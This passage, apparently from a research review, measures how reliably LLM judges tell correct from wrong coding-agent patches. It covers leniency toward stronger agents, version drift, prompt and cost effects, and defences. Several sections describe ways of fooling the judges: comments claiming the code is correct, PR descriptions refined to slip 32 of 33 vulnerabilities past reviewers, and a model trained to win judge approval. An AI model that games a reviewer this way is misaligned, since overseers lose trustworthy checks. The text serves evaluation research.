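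Results differ greatly between agents, which the medians don't show. At GPT-6 Sol's median recall, an acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 39 for the agent with the lowest false acceptance rate and 1.1 for the one with the highest. Some of this spread is sampling error, since the strongest agent had only about 56 failed patches, and a rate measured on so few patches can easily be off by 12 percentage points. But chance cannot explain most of it. For every judge, Li rejected the hypothesis that verdicts depend only on the issue and on whether the patch passed its tests.

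### Judges accept more wrong patches from stronger agents

False acceptance rises with the agent's resolve rate. Comparing agents directly could be misleading, because they fail on different issues. Strong agents mostly fail on hard issues, where wrong patches may be difficult to recognise whichever agent wrote them.

Li therefore compared failed patches for the same issue. Suppose agent A and four other agents all failed an issue, and a judge accepted A's patch and one of the other four. A's contrast on this issue is its acceptance rate of 100% minus the others' rate of 25%, or +75 percentage points. Li averaged these contrasts over all the issues where the comparison was possible, weighting each issue equally, to test whether the judge was unusually lenient towards A's failed patches.

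Stronger agents had higher contrasts. The rank correlation between contrast and resolve rate, which would be 1 if both put the agents in the same order, was 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol. Depending on the judge, the stronger half of the agents had contrasts 21 to 26 points higher than the weaker half. Judges also accepted more of the correct patches from stronger agents, but this recall rose more slowly than false acceptance, so the difference between the two shrank as agents got stronger, with a mean rank correlation of −0.75.

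Several checks support the result. When Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among patches with the same issue and test outcome, the correlation disappeared, and none of 200 shuffles produced one as large as the original. Empty patches explain little of the correlation. Every judge rejected all 271 in the sample, but excluding them lowers the mean correlation only from 0.82 to 0.78. Re-checking a sample of the test labels did not explain the correlation either.

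The cause is unknown. The judges saw neither the agent's name nor any message from it, so the difference has to come from the patches. Perhaps stronger agents make subtler mistakes. A patch that changes the right function but misses one case looks more convincing than a patch to the wrong file. Li did not test this, and the submissions also differ in ways other than the agent's strength.

A better agent raises the base rate of correct patches, and so the filter's precision, but the judge adds less to that precision because it accepts a larger share of the incorrect patches. For a judge with GPT-6 Sol's median recall, a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 53% would cut the likelihood ratio of an acceptance from 2.6 to 1.5.

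### The follow-up on OpenHands

All 35 agents used the same scaffold, so the pattern might have been specific to it. After seeing these results, Li committed to a plan for a second test with eight submissions based on OpenHands, another scaffold for coding agents. The three judges used the same prompt on the same 250 issues, and all three returned verdicts for 1,981 patches. The agents' resolve rates ranged from 50% to 73%.

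The correlation was even stronger, with a mean of 0.94 across the judges. Eight agents can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and only four of these orderings gave a correlation at least this far from zero. The four stronger agents had contrasts 18 to 28 points higher than the other four, depending on the judge. As before, the difference between recall and false acceptance was smaller for stronger agents. Leaving out any single agent did not change the overall pattern.

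This makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to one scaffold. It is weaker evidence about other software, because the issues were the same. Li found a similar tendency in published judgments of web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. All 15 automatic evaluators were more lenient than average towards the failures of the strongest of four agents, and stricter towards those of the weakest. But with only four agents, the trend was not statistically significant.

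### Issues that few agents solve

The judges rejected failed patches more often on issues that more agents had resolved. For each failed patch, Li calculated the share of the other 34 agents that had resolved the same issue. The fitted false acceptance rate was lower for issues that all of these agents had resolved than for issues that none had, by 48 percentage points for Gemini, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Adjusting for differences between agents and between repositories reduced these gaps to 20 to 24 points.

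Li had predicted the opposite. On the web tasks, judges accepted failures more often when other agents had solved the task, perhaps because those failures came close to succeeding. The reversal on code means neither pattern is a general rule. Issue difficulty may explain the result on code, since a judge that can work out the right fix can more easily see that a patch lacks it. Faulty tests could also contribute. If the tests for an issue reject good solutions, few agents will appear to solve it, and some of the patches that judges accept will be correct but counted as wrong.

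If the labels are mostly right, judges accept wrong patches most readily on issues that no agent has solved, where the filter should remove every patch. This would also help explain why strong agents have high false acceptance rates, since their failures are more convincing and a larger share of those failures is on hard issues.

### The agent's closing message

Agents usually finish with a message describing their changes, and they often claim in it that the problem is solved. A judge that reads this message might trust it too much. Li tested this on 2,100 patches that 21 agents wrote for 100 issues. Each judge scored every patch three times in random order: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The third version shows whether any effect comes from the message's claims about the patch or merely from the extra text.

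| Judge | Change in false acceptance with the agent's own message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

None of the changes is distinguishable from zero, and two of the three go in the opposite direction from Li's prediction. Each judge accepted correct patches slightly less often, but the drop was under half a point and also indistinguishable from zero. The unrelated messages had no detectable effect either. The intervals are consistent with an average increase of one to three and a half points, but not with a large one.

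Averages could hide opposite effects on different agents. There was a hint of this for Gemini, but with so many comparisons and so few failed patches per agent, it could easily be chance. The experiment also covers only a short final message, so it does not show what happens when a judge reads the whole trajectory, which contains far more of the agent's reasoning.

### Repeating the same call

The patch-only version of this test used the same prompt as the main experiment, so it also shows how stable the verdicts are. Gemini repeated its earlier verdict on 92.4% of patches, GPT-6 Sol on 90.5% and GPT-5 mini on 88.5%. When Li later repeated 100 of the original patches alongside the OpenHands test, agreement was 86–91%. Some of the differences may come from randomness in the models' output and from changes in the providers' services between the two calls.

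Repeated calls can steady borderline verdicts, but they cannot remove most of the errors, because the judge gives the same verdict on about 90% of patches when called again. If GPT-6 Sol changes its verdict on 9.5% of patches, about half of these changes should turn a wrong verdict into a right one, and the other half the reverse. With equal numbers of correct and wrong patches, the judge's median rates imply errors on 31% of patches. A second call would fix the verdict on about 5% of all patches, so roughly five out of six errors would recur.

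### Why error rates do not carry over to the next version

A team might run tests on a sample of one agent's patches, measure the judge's error rates, and reuse them when the agent changes. Medical screening uses a standard correction of this kind. The share *s* of patches that a judge accepts is *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Solving for the base rate gives

*p* = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

With *T* and *F* from the old version, the team could estimate the new version's base rate from its acceptance rate alone, without running any tests. This only works if *T* and *F* stay the same. If they change by Δ*T* and Δ*F*, the estimate is off by

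(*p*Δ*T* + (1 − *p*)Δ*F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where *p* is the new version's true base rate. Since *T* − *F* is well below 1 for these judges, the division magnifies even small changes.

Suppose both versions resolve 60% of issues, and GPT-6 Sol accepts 40% of the old version's wrong patches but 50% of the new version's. Its recall, the share of correct patches it accepts, is 77.8% for both. The share of all patches it accepts rises from 62.7% to 66.7%, so without correction the new version appears 4 points better, although it resolves no more issues. After correction with the old error rates, the new version appears to resolve 71% of issues, which is almost 11 points too high. The team would also expect 82% of the accepted patches to be correct, but only 70% would be.

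Li tested the correction on 20 pairs of successive releases, most of them model upgrades, using three judges for a total of 60 comparisons. The error in each comparison was the difference between the change in success rate estimated by the judge and the change measured by the tests. The mean error was 3.8 percentage points without the correction and 19.5 with it. The correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

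| Judge | Mean error, uncorrected | Mean error, corrected with the old version's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

Part of the added error comes from noise, because the division also magnifies sampling error in the measured rates. To separate the two causes, Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent. The correction multiplied the mean error by about 1.7 for the simulated judges and by 5.2 for the real ones, so noise alone does not explain the result. The increase also depends on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it had scored before the outage, the correction raised the mean error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

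On average, the uncorrected verdicts overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points, as one would expect if judges are more lenient towards stronger agents. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the test results did not confirm. In one comparison, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version with a newer scaffold and more reasoning effort, the success rate measured by tests fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6.

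In a parallel experiment on customer-service conversations, Li traced one shift in error rates to a habit of the agent. The written policy barred agents from messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, but the grading did not enforce this rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke it constantly, and GPT-4o much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful retail conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Its verdicts rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude at retail tasks, although the grading showed GPT-4o to be 9.0 points worse. Error rates measured on one of these agents would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

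The remedy is to run tests on some of the new version's own patches, and using the judge only slightly reduces the testing needed. With 80 issues tested for both versions, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates was 14.9 points wide using the tests alone and 14.2 points wide with the judge's verdicts added. To estimate the filter's false acceptance rate, a team needs enough wrong patches from the current agent. With 50 wrong patches, an estimated rate of 40% would still be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

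### Combining judges

Li also combined the three judges and measured how well the combinations compared successive versions. A majority vote had a mean error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the single judges' average of 3.8 points. Averaging the three probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points, about the same as GPT-5 mini alone. With both methods, the errors still depended on the agent.

Combining judges worked better on the customer-service conversations, where GPT-6 Sol was biased against one agent and the other judges mostly favoured that agent, so their errors partly cancelled out. On patches, all three judges are too lenient towards the same agents, so their errors cancel out much less.

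Kudum and colleagues also found little benefit from combining judges. They showed judges one passing and one failing patch for each issue and checked whether the passing patch received the lower failure score. The best single judge ranked the pair correctly 73.5% of the time. They tried averages, votes, several fitted models and rules for choosing which judge to trust. The best of these reached 74.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding Gemini's score improved the three weaker judges, but Gemini's score alone was just as accurate as those combinations.

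### Other judges and other patches

The same experiment provides error rates for five judges on a newer benchmark. The 200 test issues came from SWE-rebench, a set of Python tasks designed to limit overlap with training data. One agent, based on the model Qwen3-Coder, wrote all the patches. The judges saw the issue, the patch and up to 40 lines of code on either side of each change, and estimated the probability of failure. Kudum and colleagues calibrated these estimates on other repositories and accepted a patch if its failure probability was below 50%. Their reported acceptance rates and losses imply the following error rates.

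| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 44% | 25.5% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Grok-4.3 | 50% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 53.5% | 37.5% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37% | 61.5% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 comes close to GPT-6 Sol's median results in the larger experiment. DeepSeek accepts correct and wrong patches at almost the same rate at this threshold, so its verdicts are nearly worthless. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which appears in both experiments, rejected 24% of correct patches in this one but typically only 9.6% in the larger one. The different thresholds may explain part of the gap. This test is also harder because each issue contributes one correct and one wrong patch, so a judge gains nothing by recognising which issues are easy.

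The judges described so far could read only the text they were given. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let three Claude 5.5 models open the repository and run commands, including tests that the models wrote themselves. The models still had no reference patch or grading tests. All 90 patches were for Django, a Python web framework, and had passed the benchmark's own tests. Of these, 55 were labelled wrong based on stronger tests, with some labels corrected by hand.

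| Judge, at high reasoning effort | False acceptance | False rejection | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | 6% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 11% | 1.7 |

These false acceptance rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the wrong patches had already passed one set of tests and should be harder to spot. Some may not be wrong, since a model that reviewed the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55, the issue does not require what the failing test checks. The low false rejection rates are encouraging, but there were only 35 correct patches, so Opus's 6% represents two rejections. With less reasoning effort, false acceptance was higher for all three models, reaching 78% for Haiku at the lowest setting.

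Shen and colleagues also estimated the benefit of using such a judge after the tests. By their estimate, 16.7% of Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. Keeping only the passing patches that Opus accepts at high effort would raise precision from 83.3% to 91.2%.

Their results also bear on whether judges look better on SWE-bench Verified because they have memorised the fixes. For 38 of 67 issues, Opus could reproduce every line of the official fix that was not already in the issue text, given only that text. But at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fixes it had fully memorised, compared with 31% where it had memorised the fix partly. Opus may have accepted patches because they looked similar to the memorised fix. However, the groups contained only 28 and 26 wrong patches, and the issues with fully memorised fixes may have been harder to judge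 for other reasons.

The patches in these three experiments were all for Python projects. For Java, *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tests judges on a related task, checking how a model has combined two conflicting versions of a file. Its main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded benchmark results and was much stricter than the patch judges. On 292 human-labelled cases, it accepted 64.6% of the good resolutions and none of the bad ones. Another version, which judged each resolution on its own merits, accepted 15 of 16 good resolutions and 2 of 4 bad ones in a small sample. Both results are weak evidence about judging patches for Java issues, where the code has to fix a bug rather than reconcile two existing versions.

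Judges have done worst on longer patches. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average change covers 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. The second agent could read the patched repository but not run code.

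| Model | Average estimate | Patches actually correct | Chance of scoring a correct patch above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A judge that guessed at random would score 0.5 in the last column, and with only 100 tasks, none of the three models is clearly better than that. Agents that estimated the chance of success before any patch existed scored slightly higher than the reviewers for every model (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although the differences are too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimating beforehand gave a browser change a 45% chance because it might need a setting name that was hard to find. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate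 to 82%, but the patch failed.

These models are older than most of the judges in the other experiments, and each was judging its own model's patches. Judging their own patches cannot fully explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both overestimated success whether they were judging their own patches or the other model's.

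Asking the reviewer to search for bugs before giving an estimate lowered its estimates. The share of failed patches given at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for correct and wrong patches, which has the same effect on a filter as raising the threshold. For Gemini and Claude, they fell further for wrong patches, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

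## Experiments on prompts, explanations and stated costs

Li varied the agents and kept the judge's instructions almost constant. Two other experiments kept the code the same and changed the instructions. One also asked the judge for an explanation and a fix, and the other told the judge how serious a mistake it would be to accept an incorrect patch.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested judges on short Python functions from over 700 tasks in three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain small programming exercises, and QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects. Each task has a written requirement, a correct solution and a buggy version with a fault such as a missing step, wrong operator or wrong value. The judge receives the requirement and one of the two versions, but no tests.

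The shortest of the three prompts asks only for a yes or no on whether the code meets the requirement. The second also asks for a brief explanation. The longest asks for a yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected version of the code. Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate, in per cent.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
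|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 26 | 0 / 59 | 0 / 73 | 4 / 36 | 0 / 74 | near 0 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 26 | 7 / 23 | 5 / 34 | 10 / 35 | 11 / 35 | 8 / 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 / 26 | 1 / 34 | 1 / 36 | 7 / 59 | 7 / 56 | 5 / 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 / 57 | 7 / 87 | 6 / 84 | 4 / 75 | 0 / 92 | 2 / 88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7 / 36 | 15 / 31 | 5 / 49 | 5 / 61 | 7 / 48 | 4 / 74 |

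All five models rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, in all three collections. The explanation alone had a less consistent effect, and with it Mistral accepted more code. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, the number of correct functions it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy functions it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. It therefore lost about 14 correct functions for each additional buggy one it caught. With equal numbers of correct and buggy functions, the longest prompt is better only if keeping a buggy function is at least 14 times as bad as losing a correct one.

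In the longest prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation and the fix. If a model answers in this order, writing the explanation cannot have influenced its verdict, so the request for an explanation and a fix probably made rejection more likely. Jin and Chen call this overcorrection, meaning that a model tends to treat code as faulty when it has to explain and repair faults. They also note that longer prompts may suggest other standards, such as good style or speed.

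Most of the explanations don't mention such standards. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main complaint. Nearly half (48%) claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% claimed a boundary error (such as < where the code needs ≤), and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare.

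A reviewer cannot rely on a judge's explanation to check its verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to find explanations that contradicted the verdicts they accompanied. It found 61 in GPT-4o's own output, and in 93% of these the model had rejected code that it described as correct. It found 147 in Gemini's output, and in 88% of these the model had accepted code while describing a fault in it. Even when the judges rightly rejected buggy code, their explanations identified the correct type of bug only 38–75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. They described the right symptom at least 91% of the time, but this is easier because there are only a few symptoms, such as wrong output or a crash.

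Longer prompts do not always make judges stricter. An earlier experiment in Jin and Chen (2025), *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested two prompts that do not ask for a fix and put the verdict last. With one, the judge lists what the requirement demands and checks the code against each item. With the other, it describes the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour, then compares them. These prompts produced fewer false rejections than a bare yes-or-no question in 14 of 18 combinations of prompt, model and collection. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the rate fell from 48% to 28% with the first and 15% with the second, while asking for a fix raised it to 89%. But the experiment included only correct code, so the new prompts may simply have made the judges accept more code, whether correct or buggy. The rates also vary between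 experiments, and GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval with the bare question was 48% in this one but 26% in the later one.

Having the judge do some work before its verdict can also reduce false acceptance. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found this on school maths problems. A judge told to recompute the answer and compare still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. For a patch, the judge would write its own fix first. However, two correct fixes rarely match line for line, so the judge would still have to decide whether the differences matter. Google's fix specification applies the same idea more loosely.

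### Running the judge's own fix

A computer can run a proposed fix, which gives a way to check the judge's objection. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter acts only when the judge rejects a function and supplies a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original.
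- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix broke working code, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter lets the rejection stand.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be wrong. The filter then uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests. If this doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

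The table shows error rates for the longest prompt, averaged over the five models.

| Collection | False rejection, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter recovers more than half of the correct functions that the judges rejected and accepts only a few more buggy ones. The increase in accepted buggy programs is larger on QuixBugs, which Jin and Chen attribute to thin test suites that some of these programs pass.

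However, these results are weak evidence of how well the filter would work on new bugs, because it uses the same benchmark tests that check whether a function is correct. A team with those tests could run them on the original code and skip the judge. Without them, the filter would depend entirely on model-generated tests, and its accuracy could be much lower. Running the two versions side by side could still help with a new bug. If their outputs differ for some input, a vague complaint about faulty logic becomes a specific question about what the program should do there. Answering that question still requires a person, a clear specification or a reliable test.

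### Telling the judge what a wrong acceptance costs

Kudum and colleagues tested the effect of telling a judge that a team is worried about bad patches. They used 720 patches for 360 issues, with one passing and one failing patch per issue, and split the issues into 160 for calibration and 200 for testing. Each of four judges saw the 400 test patches under two prompts and returned a failure probability and a decision each time. Both prompts contained the same issue, patch, surrounding code and assumed failure rate of 50%, along with a "warning" or "clear" from a separate Gemini model.

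The prompts differed in only two lines. In one prompt, both kinds of error had a cost of 1, and the judge was told to reject a patch if its failure probability was 50% or more. In the other, accepting a failing patch had a cost of 10, which lowered the threshold to about 9.1% under the cost rule explained earlier.

The judges' estimates of failure probability moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average when the penalty changed, depending on the judge. They should have stayed the same, because a higher penalty is a reason to demand more certainty but is not evidence about the patch. Part of the movement is ordinary variation between calls. In a smaller test with 40 cases per judge, estimates moved by 5 to 15 points when the prompt did not change. Changing the penalty added another 4 to 7 points for three of the judges. For DeepSeek, it added 2 points, which could be chance.

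In a controlled subset, the higher penalty lowered the average failure probability estimated by DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 by 7 to 10 points, and left Grok's almost unchanged. Lower estimates make it easier for patches to pass, which partly offsets the stricter threshold.

Kudum and colleagues then calculated the loss per issue at the 10:1 penalty. Discarding both patches loses one correct patch, so it costs 1.

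| Judge | Average movement of the estimate | Loss from the judge's own decisions | Loss with the threshold applied in code to equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 15.3 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four judges did worse than discarding every patch. GPT-5.5 had the highest loss, although it gave the most accurate probabilities of the four when the prompt did not mention costs. Its loss of 3.74 implies that it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches. Given the threshold, 97% of its decisions matched its own stated probabilities, so its high loss came from giving too many failing patches a probability of failure below 9.1%.

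Mistral often gave exactly the printed threshold as its failure probability. In the controlled subset, where the researchers replaced Gemini's signals with artificial ones, it did this in 37 of the 80 cases with an artificial "clear". It never gave that number in the matching equal-cost cases. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have decided to reject and then chosen a probability to fit. The experiment does not show which happened. It also does not show whether the cost or the threshold had more influence, because both lines changed together.

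### Keeping costs out of the prompt

The last column of the table shows the results of applying the 9.1% threshold in code to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. The loss falls for every judge, but only because at most 2.25% of patches have probabilities low enough to pass. It is never lower than the loss from discarding every patch.

Kudum and colleagues also built a pipeline that keeps the estimate and the decision fully separate. The judge sees the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, and reports only a failure probability with its reasons. Gemini scores the patch independently. A formula fitted on the calibration issues combines the two scores:

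*p̂* = σ(β₀ + β_R *z*_R + β_M *z*_M).

Here *z*_R and *z*_M are the log-odds of the judge's score and Gemini's score, the β values are fitted weights, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Ordinary code then compares *p̂* with the threshold for the costs the team has chosen.

When accepting an incorrect patch and rejecting a correct one carried equal penalties, the pipeline accepted 58–68% of patches, depending on the judge. The loss per issue was 0.69 to 0.85, compared with 1 for keeping or discarding every patch. These figures imply that 56–63% of accepted patches were correct, up from 50% without a filter. When the penalty for accepting an incorrect patch was ten times larger, the pipeline accepted nothing, because no patch had a combined failure probability below 9.1%.

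Separating the probability estimate from the decision made little difference at equal costs, where the average loss was 0.79 for the pipeline and 0.83 for judges that gave both in one call. It helped more at a cost ratio of 10:1, where the pipeline's loss was 1 and the single-call judges' losses ranged from 1.37 to 3.74. The team can also change the costs later without calling the judge again. But the pipeline cannot make weak scores strong enough to justify accepting a patch when the cost of a mistake is high.

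Code was also better at updating probabilities. In another test, the judges received a warning or an all-clear with a stated accuracy of 55%, 80% or 95%. A warning that is right 80% of the time should multiply the odds of failure by 0.8/0.2, or 4. In 11 of 12 combinations of judge and stated accuracy, doing this multiplication in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the judge to revise its estimate.

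### Comments, names and labels

Judges' verdicts also change with features of code that don't affect what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 correct and 200 wrong programs in each of five languages, all of which people had submitted to beginner programming contests. They removed all comments, then made edits that didn't change the programs' behaviour. The table shows the effect on GPT-4o's verdicts for Python.

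| Edit | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% | 15.4% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 20.4% |
| One unused function added | 32.8% | 22.3% |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% |

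False acceptance ranges from 17.5% to 49.0%, and when it falls, false rejection usually rises. The sum of the two rates stays between 49 and 57 percentage points. The edits therefore mostly change how readily GPT-4o accepts code, with little effect on how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones.

Other models had similar weaknesses. The "correct code" comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's false acceptance rate on Python from 17% to 42%. Adding eight unused functions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate from 37% to 53%. When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before scoring, the average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but its false rejection rate on unedited programs rose from 20% to 36%.

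Labels have a similar effect when a judge compares two programs. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed judges one correct and one wrong program and attached a note to whichever came first. On bug repairs, one note called the first program a refined revision of the second. With this note, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 74% to 84% when the first program was correct and fell from 80% to 68% when the second was correct. Average accuracy over both orders barely changed. The effect occurred even though the prompt told the judge to write its own answer first.

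Research on security review has produced similar findings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment with eight models in which author names, task descriptions and earlier scan results mainly changed how readily a model flagged code, not how well it recognised vulnerable code. The paper also cites mixed evidence on deliberate deception. In one test with 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. In another, attackers repeatedly refined their pull request descriptions and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past automated reviewers. Li found no detectable effect from agents' ordinary closing messages, so text not designed to deceive may do little harm.

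If a cue shifts the scores of all patches equally, a team can compensate by adjusting the threshold. Cues that appear in only some patches are a bigger problem, such as when one agent often writes comments saying its code is correct. Removing comments before judging is one possible defence. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which separating code from comments that the model cannot verify worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

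### Strict with small functions, lenient with agents' patches

Jin and Chen's judges mostly err by rejecting correct code, while Li's mostly err by accepting wrong patches. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o accepted only 2% of the buggy HumanEval functions when asked for just a verdict. In Li's, GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model, accepted 40% of a typical agent's wrong patches. The two experiments differ in the models, the prompts, the size of the code and how the wrong code was produced.

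The age of the models is unlikely to be the main reason. Moon and colleagues tested two of the same models as Jin and Chen and found the opposite pattern in false acceptance and false rejection rates, as this table shows.

| Code | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval functions with planted faults, verdict only | 2% / 26% | 9% / 26% |
| MBPP functions with planted faults, verdict only | 4% / 36% | 10% / 35% |
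| Python contest programs with the contestants' own mistakes | 37% / 15% | 37% / 20% |

Both models are strict on the exercises and lenient on the contest programs. GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer wrong patches than the older GPT-5 mini, so newer models are not always more lenient.

Prompts explain part of the strictness. Jin and Chen tested this directly and found that asking for a fix clearly increased false rejection. But GPT-4o accepted less than 4% of the buggy HumanEval and MBPP functions under all three prompts, so leaving out the request for a fix does not make a judge lenient. Moon and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before answering, which may account for some of the contrast in the table. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling reviewers to search for bugs first also made them stricter on agent patches. Neither Li nor Kudum and colleagues tried asking for a fix, so the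 size of that effect on patches is unknown.

The best-supported explanation is the origin of the wrong code. In Li's experiment, GPT-6 Sol's false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on which agent wrote the patch. GPT-6 Sol was more lenient towards stronger agents, and differences between the issues could not explain this. It was about as strict with one agent's mistakes as GPT-4o was with planted faults.

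Zhou ran a more controlled test on maths problems. Training a small model to win a judge's approval barely changed the number of wrong answers, but the share of them that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. The questions and the judge were the same, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Something similar may happen with coding agents, even when nobody trains them against a judge. An agent that tests its work before submitting it will remove many of the obvious mistakes and leave ones that are harder to spot, whereas planted faults have not been filtered in this way.

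Task size may matter too, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. A short function usually contains everything the judge needs, whereas a patch may depend on code elsewhere in the repository, as in the SymPy example. But judges can also be lenient with short programs. In another of Zhou's tests, a small Qwen model accepted about 45% of its own wrong solutions to programming problems. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports that 14 models, checking whether programs had certain properties, missed 1,069 violations and reported only 148 that did not exist. The models most often missed a violation because they overlooked the input or path that triggers it.

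Ambiguous task wording could also explain why judges rejected some correct functions. Jin and Chen point out that a short requirement may allow several behaviours, while the official solution implements only one. A judge that interprets the requirement differently will then reject code that counts as correct. Jin and Chen did not measure how often this happens.

Researchers could separate the effect of code size from that of the fault's origin by planting small faults in correct repository patches and mixing these patches with agents' failed attempts at the same issues. If a judge caught the planted faults but missed the agents' mistakes, code size could not explain the difference.

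## What a reference solution or a human-checked rubric adds

The judges described so far had to work out what a correct solution would do. In other experiments, researchers gave the judge the grading tests, the developers' fix, or a human-checked list of requirements. These judges cannot filter patches for new bugs, but they help show how much of a reference-free judge's error comes from not knowing the answer.

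### Showing the judge the tests or the fix

*Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) made an early comparison with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The patches came from an agent called Factory Code Droid and addressed the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with small fixes. The paper's main method runs no code. The judge reads the patch, the full text of each changed function and one of the hidden tests, then predicts whether that test will pass, with a confidence from 0 to 100. It repeats this for each new test, and the method accepts the patch only if the judge predicts that all of them will pass.

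The paper's abstract reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 91.6% for predicting whether each edit works, and 84.8% accuracy for predicting the outcome of the whole patch. In the results tables, however, both figures are for individual tests. For whole patches, accuracy is 71.4% and F1 is 82.1%.

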